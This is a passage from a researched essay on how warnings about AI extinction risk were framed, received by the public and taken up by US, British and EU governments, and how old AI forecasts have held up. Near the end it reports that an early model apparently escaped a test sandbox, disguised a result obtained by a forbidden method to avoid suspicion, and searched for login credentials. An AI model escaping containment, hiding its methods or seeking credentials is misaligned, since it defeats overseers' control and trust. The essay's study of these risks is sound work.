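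Europeans are more relaxed about AI at work. In a 2025 Eurobarometer summary that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, more than 60 per cent of respondents viewed AI and robots in the workplace positively, though 84 per cent thought the technology needed careful management. Zhang and Dafoe had found that an overwhelming majority of Americans also wanted careful management.

People can also accept much of Nick Bostrom's argument without being troubled by it. Wilson, an advocate of public outreach about AI, cites a 2023 American survey in which 67 per cent thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, but 72 per cent worried about AI little or not at all. Some of them presumably expected superintelligence to turn out well, and others may have had more pressing worries.

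### Did fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

American newspapers gave more attention to other concerns about AI as they gave more to superintelligence, whereas Crawford's charge of distraction implies that the other concerns should have faded. Fast and Horvitz found that worries about ethics and lost jobs grew in the same years as worries about losing control. In the sample that Chuan and colleagues studied, the share of articles discussing ethics rose from 8 per cent in 2017 to 27 per cent in 2018, while articles discussing threats reached a record. Counting articles cannot show whether coverage of ethics would have grown even faster without the competition.

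Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 10,800 people online for three experiments between February and June 2024. They reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

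Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants at random into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had taken real headlines and used ChatGPT to rewrite them all in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in the writing would not affect the results. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how much they would matter if they happened.

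The figures below show how much reading the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing. The first and second experiments used different questions, and the third used both sets.

| What participants rated | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
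| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happened | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 were still statistically significant. So the headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk, and there is little evidence that they reduced worry about anything else.

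The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the last row, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the fall is real, people who had read about extinction thought bias or misinformation mattered slightly less by comparison, a mild form of what Crawford feared. The third experiment found no such fall, and it deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every harm instead of one chosen at random. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

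These results count against the idea that each reader has a fixed amount of worry. But people can give everything a high score on a rating scale, whereas newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, makes the same distinction. It concludes that the experiments weigh against the distraction of individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

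The argument that distraction occurs at that level depends on several steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers a version in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from the harm AI does now. The first step is doubtful because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. The second is also doubtful because more investment in AI could equally make people look harder at its present faults.

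### Persuading people and getting them to act

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people write to their representatives, since raising their concern by a quarter of a point does not. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

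They used maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 rounds, a respondent saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling, so each respondent saw every message about three times. This method forces people to choose, whereas they often give every message a high mark when they rate them separately.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results adults under 25 ranked it fourth of the six.

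To explain the result, Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that the test did not examine any of them. The test also had only three messages on each theme, so the wording of one could strongly affect how a theme did. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt reality, and a better-written warning about extinction might have done better.

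The method only ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether any of them would move people to act. Nobody in the test had to sign a petition or phone an official. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own prospects with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling theme may therefore not produce the most action.

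In a small study by Wilson, 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives, spent about three minutes reading one of four short texts about catastrophic risk. Afterwards 79 per cent said they were more concerned, and about 80 per cent said they were more in favour of federal regulation. Wilson had no control group and asked people to judge how much their own minds had changed, which encourages answers that please the person asking. His finding is still compatible with the message test, because most people can find a text about extinction persuasive and still prefer a message about their children's safety when they have to choose.

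Neither study tested whether people understood the risk better. Musk's remark about demons could leave someone persuaded but badly informed, while a careful reader of the AAAI panel's report might be better informed and less worried. To measure understanding, researchers would have to ask participants what the experts disagree about, how likely they think the harm is and when they expect it, and then compare the answers with what the warning said. Etzioni would have cared most about this result because he wanted the public to hear the qualifiers in the warnings, though a campaigner may care more about signatures.

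### Reading the experiments back to 2015

The participants in these experiments differed from newspaper readers in 2015 in ways that probably affected the results. By 2024 many had used a chatbot, and they had lived through the extinction warnings of 2023. Even the control group in Zurich's experiments had probably come across the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Five more headlines may have affected these people less than Hawking's sentence affected someone new to the idea, and the effect on their other worries may also have differed.

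The message about children would have been much weaker in 2015, when no campaigner could have pointed to cases like those of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Americans in their focus groups kept returning to these two cases. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023, and rose only when such deaths were in the news in August 2025.

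If someone had run the message test in 2015, jobs would very likely have beaten extinction then too. Pew found widespread worry about automation in 2017, and The New York Times had been printing more about lost jobs for several years before that.

The people who warned about superintelligence in 2015 mostly wanted to reach scientists and donors, not to get the average American to sign a petition. Their message had worked very well on Musk, even though it would rank last with the general public.

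## Which framings reached governments

By 2016, the people who warned about superintelligence had reached government officials as well as scientists and donors. That year, government advisers in Washington and legislators in London and Brussels wrote about machines that might surpass human intelligence. They mentioned extinction, the risk that most worried the people giving the warnings, mainly to set it aside. They borrowed freely from researchers who presented safety as engineering, and their most practical advice was about harms that were already visible.

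A mention by a government commits nobody to anything. A recommendation is a stronger response, funding or a new institution is stronger still, and an enforceable duty is the strongest.

### How to trace influence

Officials rarely explain where they got an idea, so anyone tracing influence has to infer it from shared wording, cited papers, people who moved into government, and funding, each of which can mislead.

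The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter called for reaping the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". The European Parliament's draft resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (May 2016) called for sharing those benefits broadly "while as far as possible avoiding potential pitfalls". The resolution's wording may have come from the letter, but the phrase is common enough that it could easily have been written independently.

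A citation shows that an official or an official's assistant found a paper, but not that the paper changed a decision, because people also look for references after making up their minds. Appointments are weak evidence of influence for a similar reason. In 2024 the US government chose Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, to lead safety work at its new AI Safety Institute, but a government that makes such an appointment has already decided to take the subject seriously. Elon Musk's 2015 gift helped to pay for a joint policy centre at Oxford and Cambridge, and researchers from both universities gave evidence to Parliament. The gift may help explain why such researchers had time to testify, but it doesn't show whether their evidence influenced anyone.

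Timing is probably the weakest evidence that a framing reached a government, though it is the most tempting to use. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics and AI on 20 January 2015, nine days after the open letter appeared. But the group's main task was to draft civil law rules, and parliamentary committees seldom move that fast. A single event may also prompt several governments at once. AlphaGo won its match in March 2016, British MPs opened an inquiry into AI the same month, and the White House announced a series of workshops in May. Both governments might have acted even if nobody had written about superintelligence.

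Nobody can find out what officials would have written without the researchers, so nobody can establish whether the researchers caused officials to use these framings. Readers can at least compare successive drafts of the European documents.

### The White House report of October 2016

On 12 October 2016 the Obama administration published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It followed five public workshops and a request for comments that drew submissions from nearly every side of the argument.

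The council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, fairly summarized the idea of an intelligence explosion, which might leave people without control of their destiny at best and "extinct at worst". It called this a "dystopian vision" long familiar from science fiction. It attributed the recent attention to "some influential industry leaders" and credited "many researchers" with a more positive view, in which intelligent systems work as helpers and teammates. A reader would conclude that the fear came from business leaders and that scientists were hopeful, although Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had also warned of the risk.

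The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", relying heavily on a forecast of AI progress. In the covering letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's broad intelligence within 20 years. The council also endorsed what it described as private-sector experts' consensus that general AI was at least decades away.

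Some of the council's own evidence fits poorly with Holdren and Smith's 20-year forecast, which ran to 2036. The council cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which half the respondents gave at least an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. It called these predictions "highly uncertain" but did not mention how unrepresentative the respondents were.

It also cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which had put general AI within the next 20 years. Two of the reviewers, Stuart Armstrong and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, worked at institutes concerned with existential risk. Another review found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss, which, if true, meant that the council's own forecast deserved little confidence too.

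Open Philanthropy's forecast covered the same 20 years and gave at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036. Transformative AI is somewhat different from what the officials were forecasting, but many people would call a 10 per cent chance of anything "very unlikely". The officials and the funder may have disagreed less about the odds than about how to respond to them.

Although the council set the fear aside, it did want some warning. At the workshops, officials had asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was getting close, and received three kinds of answer:

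- A single system handles a wider range of loosely defined tasks, such as all the housework a person can do.
- One method replaces several that researchers had needed for different problems.
- Researchers solve a particular hard problem, such as transfer learning, in which a program that has learned to translate English into Spanish picks up Chinese-to-French translation, or Russian poetry, much faster.

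The council recommended that a subcommittee watch for such milestones and report to senior officials. It also recommended that the government monitor other countries and that companies warn the government if they expected to reach a milestone soon.

President Obama gave similar reasons in an interview with *Wired*, which MIRI quoted. He said that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk", and saw "some prudence" in looking for signs of general intelligence on the horizon. He thought that if it was three or five decades away, later generations would see it coming and figure it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked this assumption a year later, arguing that no sign would convince people in time. Obama's remark about Musk is unusually good evidence of influence, because he named a person who had raised the subject. But he had also told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers.

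The engineering approach did best. The council quoted all five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, including the cleaning robot example, and noted that the paper's first author had spoken at its workshop on safety and control. It then recommended progress towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". It is hard to tell who deserves credit for that phrase. In its submission, AAAI, which doubted Bostrom's account of superintelligence, had asked for a discipline of that name. But Roman Yampolskiy, who wanted researchers to prepare for the worst, had used the same phrase in the title of a 2013 paper.

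The council formally recommended prioritising "basic and long-term AI research" of every kind, not safety research in particular, because companies underinvest in work that takes many years to pay off. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told one workshop that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. More money for AI research in general could bring powerful systems sooner. The council connected long-term research with safety only in its discussion of superintelligence, where it recommended work on "longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed".

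A companion document was more specific. NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, from the programme that coordinates federal research on computing, has a short passage on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". Its authors accepted that AI systems might eventually make substantial changes to their own software, and called for four kinds of research:

- designs that check whether a system still pursues its designers' original goals;
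- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it;
- methods by which a system can infer what its users value;
- frameworks of values that a self-modifying system provably cannot alter.

A plan for federally funded research cited *Concrete Problems*, Russell's paper on research priorities, and a survey of possible responses to catastrophic risk from AGI. MIRI and Bostrom had been writing about the problems in these papers for years. The passage that cited the papers mentioned catastrophe only in the title of one of them.

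Kate Crawford's concerns led to more immediate advice. The council discussed ProPublica's investigation of the software that scores defendants. It recommended that federal agencies take extra care over fairness when using AI in important decisions about individuals, and that they check the terms of grants that pay for such systems in states and cities. It also asked for a second report, on jobs, by the end of the year. None of its 23 recommendations mentioned superintelligence. MIRI nevertheless called the result "very promising", which suggests it had expected little.

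### Would the same policies do either way?

The council also argued for leaving superintelligence out of current policy because the policies the government should adopt in the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best preparation was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and to fund some research on later ones. If that is right, officials don't need to settle the argument about superintelligence, much as Seth Baum hoped the two factions of researchers wouldn't need to either.

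The claim holds for some policies but not for others:

| Policy | If the fears are unjustified | If the fears are justified |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit officials who understand AI | Useful | Useful |
| Fund research on checking and controlling AI | A modest programme | A much larger one |
| Spend more on AI research of every kind | Good for growth | Risky unless research on control keeps pace |
| Ask companies to report milestones | Helpful | Necessary, and probably compulsory |
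| Prepare legal powers to stop a dangerous project | Largely wasted effort | Essential, and slow to arrange |

Two officials could agree on every recommendation and still disagree enormously about spending, because the right amount may depend on how large the risk is. Suppose a research programme would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, the programme lowers it by 1 in 10,000. If the risk is 1 in 20, the programme lowers it by 1 in 200, which is fifty times as much and could justify a budget up to fifty times as large.

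The council could reply that it was writing only about the next few years. If general AI was decades away, the government could start with the policies that made sense in either case and add the rest when milestones appeared. This plan is sensible if the milestones are easy to see and the government can act quickly once it sees them. The council seemed to doubt that they would be easy to see, since it warned that competition might make companies more secretive and progress harder to monitor. It recommended that companies keep the government informed, but only voluntarily.

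The plan also assumed that work on existing risks would prepare agencies for extreme ones. Testing, and technical staff who can read a research paper, could plausibly help with both. The assumption is less plausible for a machine that resists being switched off, because an agency learns very little about that problem by making a sentencing program fairer.

### Did official papers of 2016 ignore extinction?

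Kayser-Bril (2026) leaves such passages out of *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch. He argues that until a few years ago policymakers used "AI risks" to mean actual, proven ones. He writes that official documents, such as American ones from 2016, "never mention societal collapse in the list of risks imputed to AI".

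Officials in 2016 knew about the extreme risk but gave it low priority. Kayser-Bril's wording suggests that they had not considered it, which is wrong. The White House report described a loss of human control that could end in extinction, and the research plan published with it called for work on confining self-improving systems. A narrower version of the claim is defensible, because the council treated extinction as a speculative scenario, and its chapters on fairness, jobs, safety and weapons dealt mostly with systems that already existed or were close.

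### Two British inquiries

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee decided to examine AI after the British government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee's report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), came out on the same day as the White House report. It quoted the 2014 warning by Hawking, Russell and their co-authors against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. The committee used the warning to illustrate a debate about whether general AI was possible, and did not explain in that passage what harm might come from dismissing such machines.

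People who feared that outcome had good access to the committee. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), Bostrom's institute and the Future of Life Institute had submitted joint written evidence with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the think tank Global Priorities Project. Owen Cotton-Barratt of Bostrom's institute also testified in person. In their chapter on ethics and law, the MPs quoted him on the need to understand how software reaches its decisions, on medical privacy, and on who should help set the rules. They also reported that DeepMind and Oxford academics were developing a "kill switch" that a system would not learn to avoid, and cited *Concrete Problems*. The same chapter cited Crawford's New York Times article in a discussion of bias.

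The MPs thought it too soon for rules covering the whole sector, but recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to identify principles and advise the government. The existential-risk groups had proposed a commission like the one Baroness Warnock led on the ethics of IVF in the 1980s. Nesta, an innovation foundation, had also proposed a "Machine Intelligence Commission", so the MPs could have taken the idea from either.

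The House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017. Beard submitted the Cambridge centre's response, *Lords AI Committee Written Evidence*, with help from Ó hÉigeartaigh and Shahar Avin, who both later co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The evidence did not persuade the peers to give superintelligence much weight. In the summary of their report, *AI in the UK* (2018), they wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". They had discussed superintelligent machines, but thought the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". A blogger at The Entrepreneurs Network, a group that supports business founders, objected the day after the report was published, pointing out that Hawking had feared superintelligent machines.

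### The European Parliament's missing sentence

The European Parliament's May 2016 draft was blunter than anything in the British or American reports. Its preamble warned that AI could surpass human intellect "within the space of a few decades" and that, if people had not prepared, this could threaten humanity's ability to control its own creation and to ensure "the survival of the species".

By January 2017 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee had cut most of this. Its *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) kept only the statement that AI could surpass human intellect, and changed "a few decades" to "in the long-term". The statement did not suggest that this might be dangerous. The committee also added a promise to consider the implications of AI "without stifling innovation". The full Parliament kept both the reworded statement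 and the promise in its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), adopted on 16 February.

The practical requests changed in the opposite direction. In the draft, members asked for research with "short-term verification" of its results, to find out what the real risks and opportunities were. In the adopted text, they asked for research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities". They also added the principle that it was essential to guarantee human control over intelligent machines "at all times".

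The members therefore strengthened the precautions but removed the most frightening reason for them. The texts don't record who asked for either change, so they can't show that the researchers' quieter approach was responsible. They do show that a majority could agree to keep machines under human control without first agreeing that those machines might cause human extinction. The EU Reporter's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2017) gives the vote as 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. The European Commission did not have to follow the resolution, but had to give reasons if it refused.

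Graded by what they asked for on losing control of AI, the documents of 2016 to 2018 reached only the lower steps:

| Document | Treatment of the risk | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| White House report, 2016 | Names extinction as the worst case, and asks officials to watch for milestones | Recommendation |
| American research plan, 2016 | Calls for research on long-term safety | Recommendation |
| House of Commons report, 2016 | Quotes the Hawking and Russell warning, and proposes a commission on AI in general | Mention |
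| European Parliament resolution, 2017 | Asks for research on long-term risks and for constant human control | Recommendation |
| House of Lords report, 2018 | Sets superintelligence aside | Mention |

Public money for the subject was also scarce, and the best example is the National Science Foundation call for proposals that Russell helped word.

### Explaining the change in 2023

The Lords committee had preferred to discuss mundane risks in 2018, but in 2023 governments went much further. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November and founded an AI Safety Institute, and the United States set up its own. Kayser-Bril notes that in September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of a one-sentence statement from that May, whose signatories had ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

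ChatGPT is the best explanation of the timing, because it was still new and officials could try it themselves instead of reading a forecast. But many ministers who were impressed by it worried about schoolwork, jobs or disinformation, so ChatGPT alone cannot explain why governments set up institutes to test the most powerful models for catastrophic dangers.

New warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio help explain that. Sceptics had long argued that the people who understood deep learning were not worried. In May 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he and Bengio signed the statement that von der Leyen repeated. Her words are the clearest textual evidence in this history of where a government framing came from, and their source was that statement, then four months old, rather than Bostrom's book.

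The warnings were still connected to ChatGPT, because rapid progress in language models had alarmed both men. Hinton already doubted in 2015 that people could control something more intelligent than themselves. He later changed mainly his estimate of how soon they might have to.

Earlier groundwork explains what form the response took better than it explains when the response came. By 2023, researchers had spent years on the control problem and had a vocabulary for describing it and lists of experiments to run. British MPs had written in 2016 that their country was "world-leading" in considering the implications of AI, after hearing Cotton-Barratt cite the Oxford and Cambridge institutes as examples. Christiano had attended the Puerto Rico conference nine years before he joined the American institute. But the groundwork that existed by 2018 had not impressed the Lords that year.

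The importance of groundwork could be tested by comparing countries that had such researchers with similar countries that did not. Britain and the United States, which acted first, had them. But both also had leading AI companies, including DeepMind in London, and that alone might have made their governments act early.

The most likely account combines the three. ChatGPT made governments want to act, Hinton and Bengio made it respectable for politicians to mention extinction, and the older community supplied people and plans. The 2023 summit would probably not have happened without ChatGPT. It might still have happened without the earlier work, but governments would have had fewer people to consult and less idea of what to test.

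Kayser-Bril argues instead that AI companies promoted existential risk to avoid regulation. In his view, executives' talk of future harms made discrimination and deepfakes seem small and implied that only the companies could control their creations. He points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 kept to it. Von der Leyen praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States seconds after her remark about extinction, and within months she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act.

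Companies had something to gain from voluntary rules, but Kayser-Bril has no document in which an executive describes such a plan, and he thinks it more likely that companies just noticed how well the message worked. His theory also does not easily explain Hinton, who gave up his job at Google before warning the public, or the extinction passages of 2016, which officials wrote when there was no AI Act to weaken.

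The AI Act's history supports each side in part. The final law included binding duties for the makers of powerful general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict these models' access to the market and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). An industry trying to escape regulation by talking about catastrophe would not have wanted that. But The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties cover many of the existing harms, in areas such as hiring and policing, that Kayser-Bril fears officials are neglecting.

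### New names and a call for human control

In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the United States' became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Security" suggests criminals and hostile states, the subject of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, while "standards and innovation" suggests help for industry. Like MIRI in 2013, the two governments chose names with an audience in mind. The new names are better evidence of what the governments wanted to be seen doing than of what the staff worked on.

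In Britain, ministers continued to refer questions about superintelligence to the renamed institute. According to the House of Lords' *Superintelligent AI* (2026), when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath raised the subject on 26 January 2026, the government answered that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether it was achievable, and that the institute would help the government identify emerging risks. *Superintelligent AI* (2026) also reproduces part of a debate held three days later, in which the minister Baroness Lloyd began her reply with AI's "transformative potential" for science, public services and growth.

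In February a peer raised the point again in the House of Lords exchange *AI Superintelligence*, asking for a commission or working group on superintelligence. MPs had asked for a standing commission on AI almost ten years earlier. The second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired with guidance from 100 experts in 30 countries, had just found that AI was improving faster than expected. The minister replied that the government was taking "a proactive, evidence-led approach" and again pointed to the institute.

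Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further on 30 November 2026, when he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI and warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

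The European Parliament had asked for constant human control in nearly the same terms in 2017, after deleting its warning about survival. Burnham again gave a reason for urgency, and as a head of government he can do more about it than a parliament making requests to the Commission. But the compact is still a proposal, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants international principles before a dedicated British law.

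## How the statements look in 2026, and what false alarms cost

Andy Burnham's warning about a tipping point is a forecast, and governments deciding whether to act on it might reasonably ask how earlier forecasts about AI turned out. Some of the warnings and reassurances of 2014 to 2017 are now old enough to check:

| Who and when | What they expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2014 | "Something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most | No catastrophe came in that time, but the claim was vague |
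| Tomaso Poggio, 2014 | At least twenty more years before machines could describe images | Wrong |
| Bart Selman, 2015 | Doubted that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians | They have become both |
| Oren Etzioni, 2015 | Nothing "remotely like A.I." in five to ten years | Very hard to defend |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2015 | AI "no sooner than 2070" | Undecided, but Hinton has abandoned it |
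| Holden Karnofsky, 2016 | At least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years | Undecided until 2036 |
| A speaker on Eliezer Yudkowsky's panel, by 2017 | No score of 80 per cent on Winograd schemas within two years | Right |

People remember these statements partly because they were bold, so counting how many proved right would not show whether the worried or the sceptical were better forecasters.

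### Forecasts of what AI would do

Poggio's forecast was the most clearly wrong, because Google's captioning software appeared about a month later. One of its captions read "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio dismissed this as automatic association without understanding, but wondered aloud to Khatchadourian whether human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong. "How do you decide?" he asked. His forecast was wrong either way, because it was about describing images, not understanding them. Even if the 2014 captions were too crude to count, chatbots in the 2020s described photographs in detail long before his twenty years were up.

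Selman expressed a more careful doubt in January 2015, when he told Popular Science that mainstream researchers expected machines to reach human level in some abilities within 10 or 20 years. He thought it "much less clear" that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, and suspected there might be "fundamental barriers". He reasoned that more computing power does not bring an explosive gain in ability, because the number of variables in a problem can grow even faster.

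The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in a similar system, FreeBSD, and wrote a working attack without human help. It also scored 97.6 per cent on that year's US Mathematical Olympiad, where Anthropic's previous model had scored 42.3 per cent. Olympiad problems have known answers, but during 2026 AI systems also solved problems that research mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

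Selman had only expressed doubt about machines' ability to program, so he was not strictly wrong. But he gave that doubt as a reason superintelligence was "not that big of a worry", since a machine that improves itself has to be good at programming. That reason no longer holds, though there may be other reasons not to worry.

Etzioni told Khatchadourian in 2015 that "nobody responsible" would predict anything remotely like AI in the next five to ten years. He presumably meant human-level intelligence, and whether any system had that by 2025 is still debatable. But by then chatbots could converse on almost any subject and write software, which made them at least remotely like it.

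At least one cautious forecast held up. Yudkowsky had used the Winograd speaker as an example of shallow confidence, but in February 2019 the record on the test was still 70.7 per cent. The speaker had named a specific score and a short deadline, which made the claim easy to check and may have encouraged the speaker to be careful.

Hinton had predicted "no sooner than 2070", but by 2023 he was predicting smarter-than-human AI within 5 to 20 years, or by 2043 at the latest. At least one of these predictions is wrong.

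Musk made his forecast in a comment on the website Edge in November 2014, a few weeks after his remark about demons. He wrote that the "risk" of something seriously dangerous was in the five-year timeframe. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, he said he was not talking about narrow AI and that this was "not a case of crying wolf". The comment later disappeared from the site. His forecast could mean that a disaster was likely within five years, which was wrong, or only that one would be possible, which almost nothing could have disproved.

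He might have counted an incident reported by The Decoder, in which an early version of Mythos Preview got out of a secured test environment, reached the internet and posted details of its method on public websites. Counting it would be generous, and it still happened more than a year after his ten-year limit. He did better on the speed of progress, which he said people could not appreciate without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind.

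Karnofsky's forecast has more than nine years to run. Unlike Musk, Karnofsky wrote down what would count. Any one of these would probably be enough:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology as important as those behind the industrial revolution.
- AI that could do the work of most full-time jobs in the world of 2016, or of jobs earning more than half the world's wages, for roughly what people cost.
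- AI for surveillance or weapons that changed society as much as the industrial revolution did.

By December 2026 AI had not clearly met any of these tests, though it was far closer to the first than in 2016. The result may strongly favour Karnofsky over a forecaster who said 1 per cent, but it can hardly count against him. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, he will have given it ten times the probability that the other forecaster did. If it does not, he will have given that outcome 90 per cent and the other forecaster 99 per cent, which is only 1.1 times as much.

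In 2016 researchers disagreed about whether AI would need a very large number of specialised insights or a few methods that worked on almost everything. Karnofsky thought the question was open, but his forecast drew on the idea that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough. Language models have since given strong support to the view that a few general methods could be enough, because developers have taken systems trained mainly to predict the next word and extended them to translation, programming and mathematics.

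### Forecasts of catastrophe

Nobody can yet check the forecasts of catastrophe in this way. Nick Bostrom wrote about what would happen if people built a superintelligent machine without knowing how to control it. Nobody has built one, so the absence of a disaster is not evidence against his argument.

Even a forecast of steady yearly risk would be hard to test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and another puts it at 1 in 10,000 a year. The chance of eleven years without a catastrophe is about 90 per cent on the first estimate and about 99.9 per cent on the second. Eleven such years would therefore favour the second estimate only slightly.

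When Poggio and Selman offered reassurances, they underestimated what machines would do, which suggests that any danger from very capable AI is closer than they thought. Their error does not show that a catastrophe is likely, because it leaves open whether people can control such machines.

Researchers can still check some steps in the argument. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's own safety report, described two more incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview. In one, the model came across an answer by a forbidden method, then tried to make its result look less accurate to avoid suspicion. In another, it searched running programs for login details. Bostrom and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described similar behaviour years earlier, when no system was capable of it. The incidents show that these problems occur in real systems, but nobody can calculate a probability of extinction from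 them. Anthropic reported that the final version misbehaved less often than its predecessor, though it could do more damage when it did.

### When a warning is worth its cost

The weighing of cost against expected loss that can justify a research grant can also justify acting on a warning. Under the cost–loss rule, the version that people use for weather forecasts, a precaution is worth taking when

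p × L > C

A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss avoided is greater than the precaution's cost. In an invented example, a precaution costs £10 million and would avoid a loss of £100 million, so it is worth taking whenever the probability is above 10 per cent. At 15 per cent, it avoids an average loss of £15 million. If officials acted on 100 such warnings, about 85 would be false alarms, but the policy would still save £500 million overall.

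The simple rule leaves out what happens to trust. If T is the future harm done by each false alarm, the rule becomes

p × L > C + (1 − p) × T

To estimate T, suppose that 20 similar warnings will follow, each worth £5 million if everybody heeds it. If one false alarm makes 5 per cent of people ignore all the later warnings, T is 20 × £5 million × 0.05, or £5 million. If it makes 10 per cent ignore them, T is £10 million.

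Officials can also lose trust by staying silent before a disaster. If M is the harm from that loss of trust, the benefit of warning rises to p × (L + M). With a 15 per cent chance of harm, the answer changes twice:

| Assumption about trust | Average benefit of warning | Average cost of warning | Warn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | £15m | £10m | Yes |
| A false alarm costs £5m | £15m | £14.25m | Yes |
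| A false alarm costs £10m | £15m | £18.5m | No |
| A false alarm costs £10m, and silence before a disaster costs £50m | £22.5m | £18.5m | Yes |

A false alarm can matter even when the possible loss is extinction, because it may lead people to ignore the real one. The harm from lost trust then grows with the size of the disaster. Suppose that a public alarm today would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000, but that if it looks false, people will respond 2 per cent less effectively to a later, better-founded alarm. If a full response to the later alarm would have removed a risk of 1 in 100, the lost trust adds a risk of 1 in 5,000, twice what the early alarm removed.

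Enormous stakes are therefore a better argument for funding research than for warning the public early. When a grant comes to nothing, few people hear about it and T is close to zero. Whether to warn the public also depends heavily on how badly false alarms damage trust.

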